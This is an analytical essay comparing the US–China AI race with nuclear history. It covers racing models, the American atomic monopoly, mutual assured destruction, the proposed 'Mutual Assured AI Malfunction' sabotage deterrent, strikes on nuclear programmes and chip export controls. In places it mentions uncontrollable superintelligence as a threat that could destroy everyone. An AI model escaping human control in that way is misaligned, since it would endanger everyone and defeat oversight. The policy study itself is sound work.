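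Published models divide in a similar way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner gains complete dominance and the loser effectively loses its sovereignty, and its players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. The firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but don't race if it is high. The high-risk result is more hopeful, but it requires the firms to recognize that the risk is high.

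Kluth thinks chicken fits AI better than the prisoner's dilemma. He argues that players who meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma can settle into a stable peace, as the superpowers did, but that nothing about AI is stable. He would like Washington and Beijing to play the stag hunt instead, in which both would gain most by cooperating to secure AI's benefits. They can't simply choose to, because the game they are in depends on what each side believes would happen if it lost. A government that believes a Chinese lead would end American independence is in a prisoner's dilemma, no matter how large the benefits of cooperating are.

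### When safer technology brings more danger

The third condition for a race is that moving faster means taking less care. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) explain in *Safety Not Guaranteed* how safety research can nevertheless increase the danger.

In the model, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or use the technology. If it uses the technology, it chooses between a more capable version, which gives it a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides, and a weaker version that it understands better.

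A simplified example with invented numbers shows how safety research can backfire. A cautious version has a 30% chance of winning and a 2% chance of disaster. A bold version has a 60% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster. Winning has a value of 100 and a disaster has a value of −400.

- The cautious version is worth 30 − 8 = 22, and the bold one 60 − 80 = −20, so the state chooses caution. The risk of disaster is 2%.
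- Researchers then cut the bold version's risk from 20% to 8%. It is now worth 60 − 32 = 28, so the state switches to it. The risk of disaster has risen from 2% to 8%.
- If the researchers had cut the bold version's risk to 1%, the state would also have switched, but the danger would have fallen.

Similarly, people drive faster when their brakes are better. The effect depends on how hostile the two sides are. If beating the rival were worth 300 instead of 100, the state would have chosen the bold version from the start, and cutting its risk from 20% to 8% would only have reduced the danger. Stafford and colleagues find that, in general, safety research is more likely to reduce the danger between bitter enemies than between mild rivals, because bitter enemies are already taking the risks. For AI, this is a reason to aim for large improvements in safety and to be wary of small ones that make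 a bold release look acceptable.

They also find that being somewhat behind can be more dangerous than being level. A state far behind gives up, and a state with little hostility to the leader waits. But a hostile state that is only slightly behind may decide that cutting corners is its only chance to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. Participants who were behind showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. The choices were moves in a game, so the result shows a tendency in people rather than the behaviour of governments or companies. Still, it suggests that keeping a rival slightly behind may not be a safe policy.

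Evidence is mixed on whether AI companies are sacrificing care for speed. War on the Rocks notes that their business depends on getting models to as many users as possible, as quickly as possible. But it also reports that Anthropic first shared its Mythos 5 model only with trusted organizations so they could fix security flaws, and that OpenAI recently delayed its most advanced model. Companies in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not hold back their models like this. Some AI company leaders have also called for everyone to slow down together, which suggests they feel the pressure to race and would like to escape it.

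### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, called for an AI Manhattan Project. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* recounts that the commission made the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, its top recommendation. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has used the phrase "Manhattan Project 2", and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes his department's post on X: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

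The best argument for such a project, though its supporters seldom make it, is that a single national programme could end the race among American companies and, with no domestic competitor, might take more care. But the government has been doing something different with the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for scientific research. CAFE points out that the Manhattan Project built a bomb that the government owned, in a war that Congress had declared. Genesis invokes the wartime project's name but lacks its public ownership, and is building a platform with private partners on commercial terms that nobody has settled.

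Rebecca Gibbons argues in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Part of her case concerns "surety", the Defense Department's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. States guard their bombs with soldiers and design them so that nobody can use one without permission, while AI companies try to spread their product widely. She thinks the most advanced models need the same surety if they are as dangerous as some experts claim, but she doubts that this is possible. She wants to give the government time to deal with the dangers, which is nearly the opposite of what the Commission asked for. She also recalls that signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt became Einstein's biggest regret.

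Her objection about surety is a good one, because guarding the bomb was as much a part of the Manhattan Project as building it. The label's other weakness is that it assumes a rival already has a crash programme. If the United States announced one because it feared a Chinese one, Beijing would have good reason to start its own, as Moscow did after Hiroshima, and this would create the race that the United States had believed was already under way.

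Belfield says a government should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before it starts to sprint itself. He suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where computing power goes and what other governments spend. Tracking publications worked in the 1940s, when Soviet physicists noticed that American papers had stopped appearing and Jones noticed that German ones had returned. It will work less well for companies that keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

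Learning more about a rival usually makes a technology race safer, but it can also make it more dangerous. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. But two states that discover they are almost level may cut safety drastically to win. Better intelligence about China would therefore probably make the competition safer, unless both governments believe that even a narrow lead will be decisive.

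## The American nuclear monopoly, deterrence and a lead in AI

The belief that even a narrow lead in AI will be decisive owes much to the example of the atomic bomb. The bomb arrived abruptly, the United States was the only country to have it for four years, and fear of retaliation later restrained both superpowers. The analogy raises three separate questions: whether AI would arrive as abruptly, whether being first would be worth more than it was to the United States, and whether anything like nuclear deterrence would follow.

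### How abrupt the bomb was

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures how abrupt an invention is by how many years ahead of the previous trend it comes. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a machine that reaches 800 now represents 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first atomic bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per kilogram. A rough calculation gives about 5,600 years. Chemical explosives went from half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength over about a thousand years, which is one doubling every 500 years. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT per kilogram, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings.

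The atomic bomb brought little or no progress in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. AI Impacts estimates that the same explosive power from an additional atomic bomb cost about $16,800 in the mid-1940s, or $111,000 if one spreads the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs. These figures are uncertain. The $16,800 estimate relies on a pilot telling an admiral, before taking off for Nagasaki, that his bomb had cost about $25 million, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

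Explosive power per kilogram probably mattered more for strategy than explosive power per dollar. Air forces could already destroy cities with long campaigns, but with a nuclear weapon a single aircraft that got through could do it. A reader of the online essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, objected to measuring the change in dollars at all.

Explosive power jumped because atomic nuclei hold vastly more energy than chemical bonds, with no useful fuel in between. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* therefore finds it natural that even the worst nuclear weapon anyone could invent would be more powerful than every chemical one. Nobody has found a comparable gap in AI, and Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against assuming one because of a half-remembered comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Writers who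 made that comparison often had in mind the abrupt start of a chain reaction. A pile of nuclear fuel does very little until it reaches a critical size, and then the reaction grows faster than the people who built the pile can respond. AI that improves AI might behave like this, but the sudden improvement in explosives between 1940 and 1945 is no evidence that it will.

Jumps as large as the bomb's are also rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Only ten events clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its trend, and they affected 12 of the trends. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. Chess programs never got ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that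 helped start the current AI boom, didn't get ten years ahead of its trend either, though that trend had only two earlier years of data.

Some of the ten events made very little difference to anyone's power, so an abrupt advance in one measure is weak evidence that its owner can dominate others. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) includes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, until its owners sold it and it was used to lay telegraph cable. The first transatlantic telegraph was more than 2,000 years ahead of the previous trend for sending a short message, but it was so slow that a text of over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

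### What the monopoly amounted to

Between July 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had very few. The official stockpile count below comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the higher count comes from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count |
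|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 549 |

When President Truman learned in 1947 how small the stockpile was, one witness recalled that he "looked grim and gray". According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. The United States did not pass that number until 1951, two years after it had lost its monopoly. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

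Using the bombs would have been slow and difficult. In his chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the political scientist Paul Avey reports that until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them. All were stationed at one base in New Mexico and would have had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948, a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. Late that year General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit the target. The typical miss was about 10,000 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

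In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of the existing war plan if every bomb reached its target. Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed attacks on 70 urban areas over about 30 days. They expected up to 2.7 million deaths, 4 million other casualties and a loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. But they thought that the Soviet Union would not surrender, that most of its people would become more willing to fight, and that its army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, though fuel shortages would weaken it later. The officers still wanted the bomb used early, because they saw it as the only quick way to seriously damage Soviet war industry.

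The bomb offset the Soviet army's strength more than it gave the United States the upper hand, because Moscow could threaten to overrun Europe in return. Avey counts about 175 Soviet divisions, which could grow to 320 within a month of mobilization, while Britain estimated in March 1949 that the West had about ten divisions to meet an attack in Europe. American estimates of how long the Soviets would need to overrun the continent ranged from two to six months.

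### What Moscow conceded

Avey thinks the monopoly made Stalin cautious. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, Truman refused, and within two weeks the Soviet command had forbidden its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past their agreed departure date in March 1946 but were gone by May. Later that year Moscow pressed Turkey to change who controlled the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and dropped the matter when Turkey refused with Western support. Stalin also restrained the French and Italian communist parties.

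The monopoly did not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe, stop Soviet work on the bomb, or prevent the Soviet Union from cutting off the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948. In July the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The Americans and British supplied the city by air, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having tried to shoot down the supply planes.

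Avey attributes Soviet restraint over Berlin partly to the bomb, but he admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered it in their decisions there. Stalin had other reasons for caution. His country was in ruins, and in 1945 the American economy produced about five times as much per person. The monopoly probably made the Soviets somewhat more cautious at the edges of their sphere of influence, but it did not let the United States impose its will on all rivals, as a decisive lead would.

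### The case for using it

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Early in 1946 General Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it could become a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued more than once in the late 1940s that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking outright, because he thought war was coming anyway and would be worse once both sides had the bomb. A reply to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* repeats a remark attributed to him: "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?"

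The argument for attacking first depends on how likely war was otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preventive war would have killed 20 million people and a later nuclear war 300 million. Attacking first saves lives only if the chance of the later war is above 20 in 300, or about 7%, and if the attack would prevent that war. Von Neumann thought a later war was nearly certain. Judging by the Harmon report, preventing it was the harder condition to meet, because the Soviet government would have survived, occupied much of Europe and had a strong reason to finish its bomb.

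In April 1950, Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in NSC-68, the policy paper that called for a large military build-up. They thought that Americans would find such a war repugnant and that bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union give in. That September, the Air Force suspended the head of the Air War College after he publicly offered to destroy the Soviet atomic sites. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg has found that similar ideas were common inside the government well into the 1950s, when the American arsenal was much larger and the Soviet one still small. Preventive war still tempted officials after the American monopoly ended because the United States could do more damage in 1952 than in 1948.

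The US government also didn't know how long its monopoly would last. In September 1948 the CIA still thought the first Soviet test would probably come in mid-1953, nearly four years later than it did. Michael Gordin points out in Asterisk that the people who knew the most secrets tended to make the least accurate estimates. Groves knew that his agents had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, and within three months in 1945 he variously suggested that the Soviets might need ten years, five to twenty, or fifteen to twenty. He had judged the obstacles well but did not expect Stalin to sacrifice so much to overcome them.

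Forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb", such as a first test, a working industry or a usable stockpile. As the years passed, many kept predicting that the bomb was still "five years" away. An AI developer that plans to use its lead for safety work must likewise guess how much of the lead is left while its rivals keep their progress secret.

### Was four years enough?

Christiano guessed in 2018 that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive and a two-year lead probably would not. He asked for corrections, and several readers offered them. One wrote that the United States "did not and could not" use its weapons to assert superiority in those years. Another thought the lead would have needed to be ten years. A third pointed out that a four-year lead in fighters, tanks or codebreaking would also have decided the Second World War, so the bomb was less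 exceptional than Christiano supposed.

The stockpile figures suggest that he was right about the shape of the curve but put the threshold too early. Two years after Hiroshima, the American lead amounted to 13 bombs on the official count. After four years it amounted to 170, and after six it would have amounted to 438, more than planners thought they needed. If the Soviet test had come in 1953, as the CIA expected, the United States would have had over a thousand bombs and much better aircraft against a country with no bombs. That might have been decisive, though Soviet armies could still have overrun much of Europe.

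The United States spent most of its nuclear lead building factories and aircraft and training crews after the bomb already worked. Software needs much less of this work. A developer that has trained a powerful model can start running copies the same day, up to the limit of its computing power, so a lead of the same length could be worth more. As one of Christiano's readers objected, though, an AI still has to act on the physical world before most bad things can happen. If its owner needs new weapons, the owner also needs factories, tests and trained crews, and would face some of the same delays as the United States did in 1945–49.

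### Would a lead in AI grow?

The leading models are now months apart. If everyone improves at the same speed, that gap stays the same. People who argue that a lead in AI could be decisive usually assume that AI will take over AI research, so that whoever is ahead also improves faster.

If two developers are six months apart and each doubles its capability every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. But if each doubling also makes research go twice as fast, successive doublings take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. The leader completes these four doublings in 11.25 months and is then 16 times as capable as when it started. The follower, on the same path six months behind, hasn't quite finished its first doubling, so the leader is almost nine times as capable, though they are still six months apart. If each doubling instead takes longer than the last because the easy discoveries are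 gone, the leader's advantage shrinks.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reduce the question to *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else holds it up, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. They think the evidence makes acceleration quite plausible.

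In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the pace of AI. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The warning is harder to dismiss because Pachocki and Clark work for rival companies that can see their own systems' results, but it is still an extrapolation. It also concerns how fast AI as a whole might improve, and if several companies automate their research within a few months of one another, all might speed up without any pulling decisively ahead.

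Sceptics doubt that research can speed up so much. Testing many ideas in AI takes large experiments, and a thousand artificial researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting to run them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI companies. More researchers could make up for less computing power in one version of their model but not in another, so the question isn't yet settled. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that even rapid progress in the laboratory would change the world slowly, because organizations take years to adopt new methods safely. Their argument applies better to the civilian economy than to a government determined to put AI to one military use.

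Whether a lead would be decisive also depends on the weapons the follower already has. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons until 1949. China, the rival that an American AI leader would most want to dominate, can already destroy American cities. A decisive lead in AI would therefore have to overcome nuclear deterrence, which the United States did not face during its atomic monopoly.

### Mutual assured destruction

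People sometimes speak of mutual assured destruction as if it began once two countries had the bomb. It depends on several premises, and the superpowers satisfied them only in the 1960s:

1. Each side can do damage that the other would find unacceptable. In 1968, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put this at a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.
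2. Each could still do it after absorbing a surprise attack.
3. Each knows this about the other, and would know who had attacked it.
4. Each believes that the other would probably retaliate, even though retaliation would no longer save anybody.
5. The leaders on both sides want to survive, and they control their own forces.

If all five hold, striking first is suicidal. Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the second, a secure second strike, is the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. Without it, weapons on both sides can make war more likely. If each country could destroy the other's bombers on the ground, each would have a reason to attack first. The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this argument in 1959, when American bombers were still concentrated on a few bases.

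An AI leader might threaten the second premise by finding submarines and mobile missiles, guiding weapons to them and shooting down whatever survived. But to overcome deterrence, the attack would have to destroy nearly every weapon. If a country has 1,000 warheads and an attack destroys 95% of them, the remaining 50 could each destroy a city. Rodriguez, who interviewed Lalwani and her colleague Sam Winter-Levy, summarizes their view that AI may make an attacker more capable but that near-certainty of success would remain extremely hard to reach. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. They think the most plausible route is a cyber attack on the links between leaders and their weapons.

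AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is less reassuring. It argues that cost, rather than physical impossibility, has always been the obstacle to a disarming strike. Cold War strategists compared the cost of adding a weapon with the other side's cost of neutralizing it, and the comparison favoured the side trying to preserve its ability to retaliate. AI could reverse that advantage if it made missile defence and tracking cheap enough.

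*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post on a personal blog, estimates that a country could become able to carry out such a strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The estimate is speculative, but even two years is much longer than the present gap between leading developers. A lead of a few months would have to grow a great deal before the leading country could safely ignore a rival's nuclear weapons. The threatened country could also use those years to add warheads or raise its alert level, which might preserve deterrence but make an accidental war more likely.

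### Deterring development instead of use

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence that would work before any country got that far. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think that it already describes the position of the major AI powers. Their argument has these steps:

1. A country that is about to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it succeeds in controlling it. With control it could dominate them, and without control it could destroy everybody.
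2. Rivals can see such an attempt coming.
3. They can stop it, starting with spying and covert interference with training, then moving to open cyber attacks on data centres and power supplies, and finally to bombing.
4. The country making the attempt knows this and can't reliably prevent it.
5. It therefore gives up the attempt or negotiates.

The name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently.

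| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What it deters | Using a weapon | Trying to build a system |
| What sets it off | A nuclear attack, which nobody could miss | A judgement that a rival is getting too close |
| The threat | Destroy the attacker's society | Damage the rival's AI project |
| Why carry it out | Revenge, or having promised to | To stop the rival in time |
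| If the threat fails to deter | Both sides lose almost everything | The project suffers a delay, and perhaps a war begins |

One advantage of MAIM over nuclear deterrence is that its threat of sabotage is easier to believe, because sabotage would benefit the country that carries it out. A president whose country has already been destroyed gains nothing by retaliating, so nuclear strategists have always worried about whether the threat of retaliation is believable.

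But for the same reason a country might sabotage its rival without first trying to deter it. Suppose that losing to the rival's AI would cost a country *D*, that sabotage has a chance *q* of preventing this, and that it has a chance *w* of starting a war that would cost *W*. Sabotage is worth it when

*qD* > *wW*.

With *q* at 30%, *w* at 10% and *W* at 1,000, a country that expects to lose 900 will attack (270 against 100), while one that expects to lose 200 will not (60 against 100). MAIM therefore requires a country that greatly fears losing to a rival's AI but still waits for a clear sign that the rival is close before it attacks.

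MAIM also requires a country to decide when to act against a rival's AI project, a decision with no real counterpart in mutual assured destruction. A nuclear war starts at a definite moment, but a company could improve its models every few weeks without any one of them obviously being the one a rival had to stop. The better precedents for MAIM are attempts to keep other countries from getting the bomb, which began during the Second World War.

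### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Norwegian commandos wrecked the heavy water equipment at Vemork in February 1943. Production resumed within months, American aircraft bombed the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock to Germany, killing 18 people. The attacks deprived German physicists of heavy water they needed for a reactor. They probably didn't prevent a German bomb, since Germany wasn't building one. Even this limited result took several operations, although the Allies knew where the plant was.

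Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 destroyed it in minutes. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme where none had existed, while forcing it to take a slower technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The programme ended only with the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed, which uncovered sites the wartime bombing had missed.

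The best evidence that an attack can stop a nuclear program comes from Syria. Israel destroyed a reactor there in September 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. However, Syria seems to have relied heavily on North Korean help, and civil war broke out less than four years later.

Iran's nuclear program has faced both cyber and physical sabotage. Around 2009 and 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, damaged perhaps a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran soon suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

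In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied attacks on nuclear facilities since 1942. They found that some had delayed the target's progress, but under conditions that later attackers would find hard to repeat. In an earlier study of 1941 to 2000, they found that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear facilities, or seriously consider it, when they had already fought that country, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies differed widely.

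In the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran, a stronger country, or one with nuclear weapons, attacked one without them. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out Moscow about it, but China tested its bomb without being attacked. In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack those sites but did not. The United States had also not attacked the Soviet programme between 1945 and 1949. Outside the Second World War, no great power has bombed another's nuclear programme. Under MAIM, China and the United States are each supposed to believe that the other might bomb its data centres.

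Delay may matter more in AI than with nuclear weapons, which favours MAIM. A delay of a few months hardly matters to a country that needs ten years to build a bomb, but it could erase a few-month lead in AI. On the other hand, Osirak was a single reactor that Iraq couldn't easily replace, whereas an AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places and restart training if it has other data centres. The attacker would probably have to strike repeatedly, and each attack would risk war.

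### The dispute over MAIM

Most critics focus on whether rivals could detect an attempt in time. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips and data centres are poor signs of progress, because a better method might produce a breakthrough with fewer of them. Progress might also be too fast for spies to follow, and the intense spying that MAIM requires could itself start a crisis. The objection is serious, because American intelligence misjudged when the Soviet Union would have the bomb even though it was looking for one device, built by one government, with a technology that Americans already understood.

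Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubt that sabotage would reliably work and worry that it would lead to escalation. David Abecassis (2025) accepts the aim in *Refining MAIM* but thinks rivals would need to act much earlier than the original proposal implies. Nobody knows when a system becomes uncontrollable, so a line drawn at superintelligence could come too late.

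In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence also worked with vague red lines and incomplete information. They argue that a large AI project employs many people and is difficult to hide, and they propose that rivals watch for the point when AI starts doing AI research by itself. They also ask what the critics would do instead, since a country that fears a rival's superintelligence will consider sabotage with or without a theory of deterrence.

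The last reply is persuasive as a prediction, and the record of Osirak and Iran supports it, but it gives less reason to expect stability. Ambiguity was tolerable during the Cold War because a nuclear attack, the event both sides feared, would be obvious when it came. Under MAIM, a government has to guess whether the event it fears has already begun. If it guesses too late, it gets no second chance, so it has a reason to act early. A developer that expects an early attack then has a reason to hide its work and spread it out, as Iraq did after the 1981 strike on Osirak.

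Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest remedies including agreed rules for escalation, data centres far from cities and ways for each side to check what the other is doing. Checking would help most, because neither side would have to guess. A country that let rivals inspect its largest training runs could show that it wasn't making a bid for dominance, and would have less reason to fear being bombed by mistake. But rivals who could agree on inspections would already have much of an arms control agreement, with the threat of sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

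## Can AI be controlled through its inputs, as bombs are through uranium and plutonium?

A government that fears a rival's AI can try to deny the rival the inputs needed to build it, which is less violent than sabotage. For nuclear weapons those inputs are enriched uranium and plutonium, known together as fissile material, and for AI they would mainly be advanced chips.

### What makes an input a chokepoint

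An ideal chokepoint is necessary, scarce and controlled by a few suppliers. It also has no substitute, and outsiders can detect it. It is either used up or easy to trace, so an inspector who knows how much a country has received also knows roughly how much the country can build.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares chips with the other inputs AI developers need. Data and algorithms are hard to withhold because anyone can copy them, and talent is hard to measure. Chips are physical objects that people can count, and two developers can't use the same computing power at the same time. An appendix compares making chips and training models with mining and enriching uranium, and lists the limits of the comparison.

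| Property | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, for every nuclear weapon | Yes for training the most capable models, but running one copy takes far fewer |
| Scarce | Yes, because few countries make it | Yes, and producers can't expand supply quickly |
| Detectable | Emits radiation | No radiation, but large data centres are conspicuous |
| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes, with a single company at some steps |
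| Hard to replace | Nothing else will do | Weaker chips or better methods can partly replace them |
| Used up or traceable | Stays in the weapon, and inspectors keep accounts of it | Reusable, though a registry could track them |

The main advantage of chips as a point of control is that they have few suppliers. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for manufacturing other companies' most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to make. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so controls on them need not affect ordinary computers.

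AI chips are harder to detect than uranium. Customs officers can find uranium by its radiation, but AI chips emit none, and AI Frontiers points to reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China. Large data centres are easier to find because they use so much electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, draws more than 25 megawatts. But most large data centres mainly run ordinary software, and a satellite photograph doesn't show what a building's chips are computing, whereas nuclear inspectors can identify a material by measuring a sample.

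The biggest mismatch is that training a model does not use up the chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing, but this difference matters more than they suggest. Each bomb contains fissile material, so a country's supply limits how many bombs it can have. The same cluster of chips can train one model after another, and the models will still exist even if somebody later takes the chips away. Counting chips therefore shows how fast a developer could build models, but not what it has already built.

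Supporters of the comparison can point to the success of nuclear controls. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), recounts that only ten countries have ever built it and that South Africa later dismantled its weapons. But if Kemp is right that most countries capable of building a bomb chose not to, controls on material deserve only part of the credit. Few governments or companies would choose to do without advanced AI, so controls on chips would face much stronger demand, even if chips were as easy to control as plutonium.

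### The uranium ore monopoly

The Americans and British tried to control uranium ore before anyone tried to control enriched uranium worldwide. In 1944 they set up a joint agency to buy the ore, above all from the Belgian Congo, which had the richest known mine. According to Ord, the two countries controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war.

The plan failed because uranium is plentiful in poorer ore. A country without a rich mine can mine and process more rock, which takes money and labour but no secret knowledge. The Soviet Union mined uranium at home, in Czechoslovakia and in occupied East Germany, where mining employed more than 100,000 people by the early 1950s. The early shortage slowed the Soviet programme but did not prevent its 1949 test.

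The controls that lasted came later and applied to enriched uranium and plutonium, which have to be manufactured. AI Frontiers therefore gets the precedent partly wrong when it contrasts AI with a nuclear technology that depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Uranium is widespread, but the plants that turned it into weapons material were scarce, and even those became easier to build once engineers had a good centrifuge.

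A country that can't buy the best AI chips is in a similar position to the Soviet Union in 1945. It can use more lower-grade chips and pay more for power and equipment. Sastry and colleagues expect buyers to do this, and expect export controls to encourage China to build a supply chain without American parts. The chip monopoly should still be harder to break than the ore monopoly was. The Soviet Union only had to find and mine more ore, while a country that wants its own advanced chips has to match machines that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But denying rivals the best chips may still fail if they can manage with a large supply of lower-grade ones.

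### How fast the need for compute falls

Every nuclear weapon still needs fissile material, and better engineering can't remove that need. The main difference with AI is that the compute needed for a given ability falls every year, as developers find better training methods and better data.

The effect is easiest to see with an example. In 2023 an American executive order, since revoked, told developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Renting enough chips for a run of that size would have cost roughly $500 million, at the prices and chip speeds that Sastry and colleagues list. If the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, then after three years it is

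10²⁶ ÷ 3³ = 10²⁶ ÷ 27 ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

If it falls sixfold a year, it is

10²⁶ ÷ 6³ = 10²⁶ ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations.

At the same rental prices, the cost would drop to about $19 million in the first case and a little over $2 million in the second. Chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, which would roughly halve both figures.

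The table shows how much compute would be needed at four different rates, starting from 10²⁶ operations.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²² |
| 10-fold | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²¹ |
| 60-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁷ |

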